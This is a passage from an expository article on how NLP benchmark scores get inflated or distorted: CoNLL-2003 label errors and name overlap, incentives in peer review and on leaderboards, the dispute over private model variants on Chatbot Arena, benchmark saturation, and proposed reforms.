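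To estimate how many errors were real, they checked 100 answers marked wrong from FLERT, a tagger that reads the surrounding document as well as the sentence. On the original dataset, 47 of the 100 were correct and had been marked wrong because of labeling errors. On CleanCoNLL, the share was 6%. The table shows how four systems scored on the different versions of the dataset.

| System | Original | Wang and colleagues | Reiss and colleagues | CleanCoNLL |
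|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flair | 92.77 | 93.75 | 92.92 | 94.21 |
| ACE, one sentence at a time | 93.56 | 94.77 | 93.48 | 95.89 |
| Biaffine tagger | 93.84 | 95.00 | 94.34 | 97.08 |
| FLERT | 93.94 | 95.28 | 94.32 | 96.98 |

FLERT's lead over Flair grew from 1.2 points on the original dataset to 2.8 on CleanCoNLL. As in TACRED, wrong labels had hidden some of the progress between older and newer systems. Part of the larger gap may come from the cleaner training data, which may have helped FLERT more than Flair. The corrections may also favour FLERT, because a tagger of the same type flagged the disagreements and the annotators saw its predictions. Rücker and Akbik judged the quality of their own labelling.

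Rueda and colleagues corrected only the test set, which avoided retraining on new labels, and kept to the original guidelines. They compared earlier corrections, chose between those that differed, and fixed errors that others had missed. In 43 of the 59 sports tables, the headline had been cut in two. One cut split "National Basketball Association", so no system could have found the whole name.

On the corrected test set, FLERT's F1 rose from 93.64 to 95.98 and LUKE's from 94.44 to 97.10, so LUKE's lead over FLERT grew from 0.8 to 1.1 points. ASP's F1 rose from 93.88 to 96.50. Its small lead over FLERT is doubtful because Rueda and colleagues ran ASP with ten seeds and took the best test output, but ran FLERT with only one.

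The remaining errors are concentrated in business news. LUKE scored 98.3 on sports articles and 92.7 on articles about the economy, which contain obscure companies and many abbreviations. In a price list for pigs, all three systems labelled "Manitoba" as a location, though it stood for the organisation Manitoba Pork. Systems can still improve on this dataset, but such gains are hard to see on the original labels.

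The corrected versions of CoNLL-2003 disagree on some labels. Under the original guidelines, "Japan" is a location even when it means the football team. Reiss and colleagues changed such labels to "organisation". All the existing systems they retested then scored slightly lower, because the systems had learned the old rule, but the ranking did not change. CoNLL# and CleanCoNLL give different labels to more than 600 of about 50,000 words and punctuation marks, so LUKE's 97.10 on one is not comparable with the biaffine tagger's 97.08 on the other.

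Two different test sets are called CoNLL++, which adds to the confusion. Wang and colleagues gave the name to their corrected version of the 1996 test set, and Liu and Ritter gave it to their new test set from 2020. FLERT has an F1 of 95.28 on the first and LUKE has 95.29 on the second. A reader who saw both figures under "CoNLL++" could easily conclude that the two systems perform equally well, although they were tested on articles written 24 years apart.

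### Names that also occur in the training data

A system can find a name in the test set more easily if the name also appears in its training data. Taillé, Guigue and Gallinari (2020), in *Contextualized Embeddings in Named-Entity Recognition*, measured this overlap in CoNLL-2003. Of the names in the test set, 52% also occur in the training data in exactly the same form and with the same type. Another 20% share a word with a training name of the same type, and 28% are new. Exact matches are most common for locations (82%) and least common for persons (14%).

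They then scored each group separately. The three systems below use the same kind of network and differ only in how they represent words. GloVe is a set of fixed word vectors.

| Word representation | Seen in training | Partly seen | New | All names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 95.1 | 85.3 | 81.1 | 89.3 |
| BERT | 95.7 | 88.8 | 82.2 | 90.5 |
| ELMo | 95.9 | 89.2 | 85.8 | 91.8 |

The overlap makes the scores look high, since every system does at least ten points better on familiar names than on new ones. It also makes progress look small, because half of the names in the test set are familiar, and on those ELMo beat GloVe by only 0.8 points, compared with 4.7 on new names. The difference was larger when Taillé and colleagues tested the same systems on OntoNotes, a more varied collection that has fewer familiar names and includes conversations and web pages. GloVe scored 76.9, ELMo scored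 83.4, and BERT, which had trailed ELMo on CoNLL-2003, scored 85.0.

Babl, Hennen and colleagues (2025), in *Random Splitting Negatively Impacts NER Evaluation*, measured the effect of shared names with newer systems. They found overlap in CoNLL-2003 and six other datasets, and trained three systems on five of the others. For each system they calculated a second F1 score that counts recall only on names absent from the training data:

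F1(clean) = 2 × P × R(clean) / (P + R(clean))

Here P is the ordinary precision and R(clean) is the share of new names that the system found. On NYT, a dataset of *New York Times* sentences, ASP's precision and recall were both 94.4%, but it found only 68.7% of the new names. Using R(clean) in place of recall lowers its F1 from 94.4 to 79.5.

| Dataset | Ordinary F1 | F1 (clean) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
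| ACE 2005 | 86.7–90.2 | 77.9–83.9 | 6.3–8.9 |
| CoNLL04 | 87.4–91.2 | 85.1–89.2 | 2.0–3.2 |
| GENIA (biology; two systems) | 79.1–80.8 | 75.9–77.2 | 3.2–3.7 |
| NYT | 94.4–95.0 | 79.5–87.4 | 7.7–14.9 |
| SciERC (scientific abstracts) | 66.3–69.2 | 64.6–67.4 | 1.6–1.9 |

The differences would be even larger if precision also covered only new names. But the systems ranked in the same order on every dataset except CoNLL04, where two of them scored almost the same on new names. On NYT, the best and worst systems were 0.6 points apart by ordinary F1 and 7.9 points apart on new names. The shared names therefore raised every system's score and, on NYT, made the systems look much closer than they were on new names.

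Babl and colleagues also varied the overlap directly. For each dataset they built 55 training sets in which between 0% and 100% of the sentences shared a name with the test set, and trained 825 models in total. The gap between ordinary and clean F1 grew with the overlap, with a correlation of 0.57. Sentences that share a name with the test set also tend to contain more names, so the training sets with more overlap gave the models more examples to learn from. The experiment does not fully separate the effect of overlap from the effect of these extra examples.

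Whether the ordinary score is too high depends on how the system is used. A company that monitors news about the same thousand firms every day will mostly encounter familiar names, so the ordinary score is suitable. The score on new names is a better guide for someone who needs to find people and companies as they first appear in the news.

### Generative models in January 2026

Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, fine-tuned eight open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters to repeat each sentence with the names marked, and tested them on the original dataset. The best, LLaMA 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, had an F1 of 93.85, and the average was 93.59. The output format affected the scores far more than the choice of model. When the models had to give each name's position by counting characters, their average fell to 61.6.

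Zhan and colleagues report that the best model surpassed all the earlier pretrained systems in their comparison, but their table leaves out LUKE and FLERT and lists ACE at 93.64, almost a point below its published record of 94.60. The lower figure is close to the 93.56 that Rücker and Akbik measured for the version of ACE that processes one sentence at a time, so the published record may come from a version that processes whole documents. The new result is lower than LUKE's average of 94.25 and FLERT's 93.94. It comes from a single run and beats the lower ACE figure by only 0.21 points. The models are small by 2026 standards, so the result does not show what the leading ones can do.

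A newer concern is that language models may have been pretrained on the test articles and their labels. Rueda and colleagues considered this likely for recent systems. Zhan and colleagues tested for memorisation by replacing the labels "organisation", "person" and so on with the letters A to D before fine-tuning. On average, F1 changed by less than 0.2 points on both the original dataset and CleanCoNLL. When they gave the models five examples instead of fine-tuning them, the scores were far lower. Both results are evidence against simple recall of the labels, but weaker evidence against other effects of pretraining on the articles, since a model that has memorised where the names are can quickly learn that "A" means organisation.

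The generative model LLaMA made different kinds of errors from BERT-MRC, an older tagger. Missed names made up 45.5% of BERT-MRC's errors but 13.7% of LLaMA's. A larger share of LLaMA's errors came from giving a name the wrong type (38.2% against 29.0%) or labelling something the original annotators had left unlabelled (25.2% against 11.1%). For example, LLaMA labelled the rugby competition "Super 12" as miscellaneous, which Zhan and colleagues counted as an error because the annotators had not labelled it. The same annotators labelled the World Cup as miscellaneous, so LLaMA's answer was probably right.

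## How reviewing and leaderboards select for high scores, 2017 to 2026

Research groups usually try more ideas than they publish. They write up the ones that raised the score, reviewers accept some of these papers, and later groups build on the methods with the best published scores. Each step favours high scores, whether they come from a better method, a weak baseline or a lucky run. This can inflate the record without any cheating, since even equally good systems produce rising record scores when only the winners are published.

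### Reviewing by the bold number

In *Emerging trends* (2017), Kenneth Church, then at IBM, complained that the literature was "turning into a giant leaderboard". He described a convention that had developed to save reviewers time. Authors write a section called "Evaluation" with a table of results, put one number in bold and state in the caption that it beats some baseline. An overworked reviewer can skip to the table and look for the bold number. Church thought papers in this form were more likely to be accepted, and imagined a future in which reviewers had little reason to read the rest of a paper and authors had little reason to write it.

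Church worried less about inflated scores than about missing explanations. Years earlier, he had heard a speaker from an industrial laboratory announce a good result but refuse to explain it because his employer wanted to keep the method secret. Church wrote that authors using neural networks now announced good results without knowing how they had achieved them. A record score alone doesn't show which part of a system produced it. In relation extraction, for example, it took a separate study to find that pretraining had added about ten points and that another fashionable idea had added nothing measurable.

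Reviewers who insist on numbers can also keep good work out. SIGIR, the main conference on document retrieval, rejected the paper on PageRank, the method behind Google's search engine. The paper later received some 10,000 citations. When Church criticised the rejection, prominent members of the SIGIR community defended it, saying the paper's evaluation was inadequate.

Critics partly blame weak leadership for the pursuit of records. In the 1980s and 1990s, a few funders and lab heads set long-term goals and designed tests to serve them. By the early 2020s, students often chose their topics from websites that list datasets with their current records, because a paper with a new record was fairly likely to be accepted at the next conference.

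The other cause is poor reviewing. For one conference in 1999, a single organiser assigned each paper to a committee of specialists, spending about two minutes on each assignment. In November 2021, the main conferences' shared reviewing system received about 3,000 submissions, roughly ten times as many as the 1999 conference. Software matched them with reviewers, many of whom were students or worked in other areas. Someone who doesn't know a subject will struggle to judge an explanation but can easily see which number is highest. One reviewer for the 2019 EMNLP conference wrote only three lines, and the main weakness they listed was that the paper's results did not beat the state of the art.

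The critics support this account with examples rather than measurements, and it can't be a complete explanation. Weak baselines were already common in retrieval papers from 1998 to 2008, long before software assigned reviewers.

### What a rank leaves out

Even a real gain in score may be of little use. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) compares leaderboards with users using the economic concept of utility, the benefit that someone gets from a product. Any increase in accuracy has some value to a user, but it counts on a leaderboard only if it raises the system's rank.

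In their example, a simple model based on short word sequences scores 78% on a task, an older neural network scores 81%, and a system built on BERT holds the record at 92%. A small, fast model that scores 85% would suit many people who can't afford to run the largest one. But it would be seven points below the record, so the leaderboard gives researchers little reason to build it.

Most leaderboards also don't account for the cost of running a system. GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, set records on several tasks when researchers could use it only through a restricted-access interface. Most leaderboards give no credit for handling unfamiliar text better or treating different groups of people equally well.

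Researchers have built more efficient models anyway. DistilBERT is 40% smaller and 60% faster than BERT and keeps 97% of BERT's performance. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge this, but argue that there would be more such models if leaderboards took efficiency into account. They want leaderboards to require figures on model size, training time, speed and energy use, so that users can rank systems by their own priorities.

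A more basic question is what a higher score is progress towards. Schlangen (2020), in *Targeting the Benchmark*, reconstructs the argument that papers introducing a benchmark usually leave implicit:

1. The dataset is a good sample of a task, such as answering questions about photographs.
2. Doing the task well requires certain abilities, such as recognising objects and understanding the question.
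3. Competent speakers use the same abilities elsewhere in language.
4. A system that scores higher on the dataset has therefore come closer to competent language use.

A system can score well on a dataset without learning the task the dataset is meant to test. On the first large dataset of questions about photographs, systems that never saw the photographs scored competitively, because the wording of the questions gave away many of the answers. A person who takes an intelligence test has usually not practised on thousands of its questions, but a language system trains on examples from the same dataset as the test, so a high score shows that the method can learn that dataset. Schlangen argues that to show it has learned the task, the trained system should also do well on a second dataset for the same task, collected in a different way.

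The retest of name finders on news from 2020 comes close to this requirement, and many of the newer systems passed. Schlangen saw better datasets and enormous progress in scores, but little systematic work on whether success at one task leads to success at others.

### What researchers believe about benchmarks

Many researchers share these doubts. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked people in the field whether they agreed with a list of controversial statements and what share of their colleagues would agree. They report the answers of 327 people who had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years.

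Of those who took a side, 88% agreed that the field focuses too much on optimising performance on benchmarks, though on average they had expected only 65% to agree. Sixty-seven percent agreed that most published research in the field is of "dubious scientific value", 19 percentage points more than they had predicted.

These mistaken beliefs may help sustain the practice. An author who thinks reviewers care about records will report one, even if the author and the reviewers all privately think it unimportant. Michael and colleagues mention a similar case in which a young researcher avoids an important topic for fear that reviewers will not value it.

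The survey reached only about 5% of the 6,323 people who qualified. Americans made up 58% of the respondents but 35% of the members of the field's main association, and more than a third of the respondents had heard of the survey through Twitter. People with complaints about the field may also have been more willing to take part. The word "dubious" is vague and could mean anything from meaningless results to unimportant ones. Even so, the 88% is high enough that a more balanced sample would probably still show a large majority.

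*It Takes Two to Tango* (Subramonian, Daumé III and colleagues, 2023) reports a smaller survey on how such doubts relate to beliefs about progress. In it, 46 researchers and engineers rated eight tasks, including named entity recognition, on scales from 1 to 6 for how clearly the field defines each task, how good its datasets and measures are, and how well current systems do. Tasks rated as having clearer definitions and better benchmarks also got higher ratings for progress, but the match was loose. For instance, respondents thought machine translation was fairly well defined but had a low opinion of the measures used to score it.

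This pattern could mean that good benchmarks help a field advance, or that people who see high scores assume the benchmark is good. The survey results fit both explanations, because the survey compares opinions only with other opinions.

### The case for shared tests

The field was worse off without shared tests. In 1966 and 1969 the engineer John Pierce attacked research on machine translation and speech recognition as deceptive glamour, and US funding for such work largely ended. Without tests, researchers could promise a great deal, declare the problem solved when the grant ended, and apply for money to work on a harder one. By 1988 some researchers considered all of syntax solved, including part-of-speech tagging, but papers continued to report improvements in tagging for thirty years.

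In the mid-1980s Charles Wayne, a manager at US government funding agencies including DARPA, revived funding by making it conditional on regular tests on shared data. Buyers and researchers both objected at first, and some researchers compared it to being back in first grade. But sponsors could now see each year whether the systems had improved, and funding continued almost without a break for three decades. The linguist Mark Liberman credits Wayne's emphasis on evaluation for this.

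Shared tests also changed how people worked. According to Liberman, researchers who had resented two tests a year were soon testing their own systems every hour. Some groups took part without funding because they found the exchange so valuable. With quick, easy feedback, a group can try many ideas that nobody could have judged by argument alone. A student's system can also beat a famous laboratory's on a test that both accept.

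Moritz Hardt, who co-designed the Ladder leaderboard, thinks competition on benchmarks drove real advances in machine learning. The retests support this view. Newer image classifiers also did better on new photographs, and the overall rise in scores on CoNLL-2003 carried over to articles published 24 years later.

Selection also continues after publication. Other groups try a new method on their own data and drop it if it doesn't help, which limits the damage from a false record score. Pretrained language models survived this process. They raised scores in document retrieval, relation extraction and name finding, and the gains held up when independent groups reran the systems.

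But this correction can be slow. Groups seldom publish a failed attempt to use another group's method, so others may waste time repeating it, and the inflated score stays in the tables that later papers copy. In document retrieval, weak baselines were common for at least twenty years. The defence is therefore strongest for large changes that many groups use, and weakest for gains of a few tenths of a point that nobody else has much reason to check.

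### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, founded in 2023, became the most closely watched leaderboard for large language models. It has no fixed test set. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The operators, now called LMArena, convert the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a strength πᵢ and sets

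P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of their contests. Because visitors keep writing new prompts, a developer can't simply tune a model to a list of known questions.

Developers could still choose which score to publish. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of 2 million contests involving 243 models from 42 providers in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and the study began after they noticed that one of these models appeared unusually rarely. They found that some providers had entered several versions of a model under code names, looked at the scores and released only one version. Between January and March 2025 they identified 27 private models from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none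 from academic laboratories.

As with the climbing record, the best of several scores is on average higher than a single score, partly because of luck in the votes and partly because some versions please the Arena's visitors more than others. Singh and colleagues simulated the combined effect and reported a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions and, elsewhere in the paper, about 50 points from 20. The gain depends on how much the versions are assumed to differ. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 10 is about 1.5 standard deviations above the average and the best of 20 about 1.9, so the first figure requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second only about 27.

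They also tried it on the real leaderboard with two of Cohere's models.

| Entries | Lower score | Higher score | Models ranked in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 1052 | 1069 | 4 |
| Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B | 1059 | 1097 | 9 |

Each score has a margin of error of roughly 20 to 30 points either way. The gap between the identical copies must be due to chance, so chance alone can move a model several places. The 38-point gap between the different versions is probably partly real, but their margins of error overlap slightly.

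### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects most of these conclusions. The operators point out that the simulation used an arbitrary variance. They estimate that a provider testing 50 versions gains about 11 points from luck after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. They argue that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. They add that in March 2024 they published their rules on testing unreleased models, that any provider could enter several versions, and that they had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025.

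The estimate of 11 points is plausible. If two models are evenly matched, each vote is like a coin toss, and a score has a standard error of about 6 points after 3,000 votes. The luckiest of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high on average. Luck in the votes therefore explains small changes in rank but not leads of 50 or 100 points.

The reply is less convincing when the versions really differ. A provider that tests 27 versions can release the one that Arena visitors like best, even if another is better at most other things, while a competitor with a single entry has no such choice. Rankings in the test-tuning experiments also changed mainly when only one side tuned on the test set.

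In an earlier response, LMArena had also said that it publishes a score only for the model a provider releases. The software developer Simon Willison objected in a blog post that a company can still enter dozens of models, pick the one that scores highest and keep the other scores private. The unpublished scores would also help outsiders judge how reliably the company builds good models.

Providers also receive data from the Arena, because visitors' prompts reach a company through its own servers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data. They put the share of fully open-source models at 8.9%, and the Arena's operators replied that open models had 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because the 8.9% excludes models whose weights are public but whose training data are not. Including those models raises the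 paper's figure to 38.6%.

Old prompts can help because visitors submit some of them again. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January 2025. To measure the possible benefit, the team trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of data. The team tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the Arena, with another language model judging the answers, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

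| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge did not improve. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed test without human votes, so the result doesn't establish how scores on the Arena itself would change. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's. But that correlation comes from existing models, and it could be weaker for a model trained specifically on Arena prompts. The experiment does show that training on one kind of prompt can greatly raise a score without making a model better at everything.

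Rankings can also be distorted when models stop appearing in contests. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, although the operators' software listed only 47 as retired. The scoring method assumes that all contests test the same skills, but the prompts changed over time. The share in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. A model that was good at Russian, for example, might have been retired before Russian prompts became common. In a simulation with four models, retiring one before the mix of tasks changed altered the final order.

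### When the leading models become hard to tell apart

A leaderboard can also stop being useful because the top scores are too close together. In a study that first appeared in February 2026, Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the best models are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest score anyone has reached. They started with 190 benchmarks from 61 reports by developers such as OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, added others from widely cited papers and targeted searches, and kept 60 text benchmarks with usable leaderboards.

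For each one they took the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, and divided the gap by its estimated standard error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

They then turned R into an index between 0 and 1:

S = exp(−R²)

If the fifth model scores the same as the first, R is 0 and the index is 1. If the gap between their scores is twice its standard error, the index is about 0.02. An index of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, and 0.9 or more as very high. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated, including 14 that were very highly saturated.

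The index depends heavily on Akhtar and colleagues' rule of replacing the number of test examples with its square root. Suppose a test has 10,000 examples and the top five scores range from 90% to 92%. The rule treats the test as having 100 examples, which gives a standard error of 4 points and an index of 0.78, or high saturation. With all 10,000 examples, the standard error is 0.4 points and the index is practically zero.

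Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated. Of those more than five years old, 55% were saturated, compared with 43% of those less than two years old, but this difference was not statistically significant on its own. In a regression that included other properties, age and the number of test examples were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The effect of size is partly built into the index, because a larger test has a smaller standard error and therefore a lower index for the same scores.

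Benchmarks written by experts held up better than others of similar age. How often a benchmark was cited made no clear difference to how well it held up, once the researchers allowed for its age. It also did not matter whether models chose from given answers or wrote their own.

Saturation, in which systems bunch together at the top of a benchmark, is different from inflation. It may reflect real progress if the systems have mastered the task, but it may also occur because the test is too small to separate them or contains mistakes. Some tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, have faulty checks that reject correct solutions. On CoNLL-2003, a system that made no mistakes would score below the record because some of the benchmark's labels are wrong.

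Models with similar benchmark scores can perform differently on real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) tested six recent models on tasks drawn from the work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, though the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. None of the six models met the standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

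The tasks come from a single organisation, and another employer might find a smaller gap or the opposite order. The difference also does not prove that either company tuned its model to the benchmarks, since the work may require skills that the benchmarks do not test, such as picking out the most important findings. Still, a buyer would have found the equal benchmark scores a poor guide to this work.

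### Hidden, renewed and dynamic tests

The most familiar reform is to keep the test answers secret, which prevents developers from training on them. Scores on SQuAD, whose test answers were secret, held up well on new text of the same kind. In the saturation study, hidden tests saturated as quickly as public ones, but this is weak evidence because only four of the 60 benchmarks had hidden tests. Secrecy also doesn't stop providers from publishing the best of many scores, as they could on Chatbot Arena even though its prompts were new to the models.

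Singh and colleagues therefore want every score to stay public, including those of private versions, and suggest a limit of perhaps three versions per provider at a time. LMArena promised neither, but announced that it would mark a score as provisional if the provider had tested more than ten models in parallel. The mark would stay until the released model had received 2,000 fresh votes. Those votes would remove most of the luck from a published score, but the provider would still benefit from choosing among different versions. The organisers of TREC discourage competition for its own sake with a simpler rule, making participants sign a form that forbids them to advertise their results.

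Other proposals would require more of the people who build benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger tests, margins of error on leaderboards, and rules set in advance for when to revise or retire a benchmark. Subramonian and colleagues want builders to write down which abilities they think the task involves, how others might disagree, and what the field could conclude if a system did exceptionally well. If builders answered the last question in advance, it would be harder to overstate what a high score means later.

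Replacing the test periodically, as the MUC organisers did, protects against both tuning and memorised answers. But each new test takes a lot of work, and someone has to run the old systems on it to compare their scores with those of new systems.

Dynamic benchmarks go further by basing each new test on the errors of current systems. On Dynabench, for instance, people write examples that the current model gets wrong. Developers add these to the data, train a new model and repeat the process, so that there is always room for improvement.

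Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) examined this idea mathematically in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*. They proved that when data collection and training simply alternate, performance improves at first but can stall after only three rounds. The results are worse if some labels are wrong, for example because annotators disagree. A nested design, in which the steps depend on one another in a more complex way, guarantees more progress but is much harder to run. Collecting more of a model's mistakes therefore does not guarantee that the next model will be better, though not every dynamic benchmark will necessarily stall.
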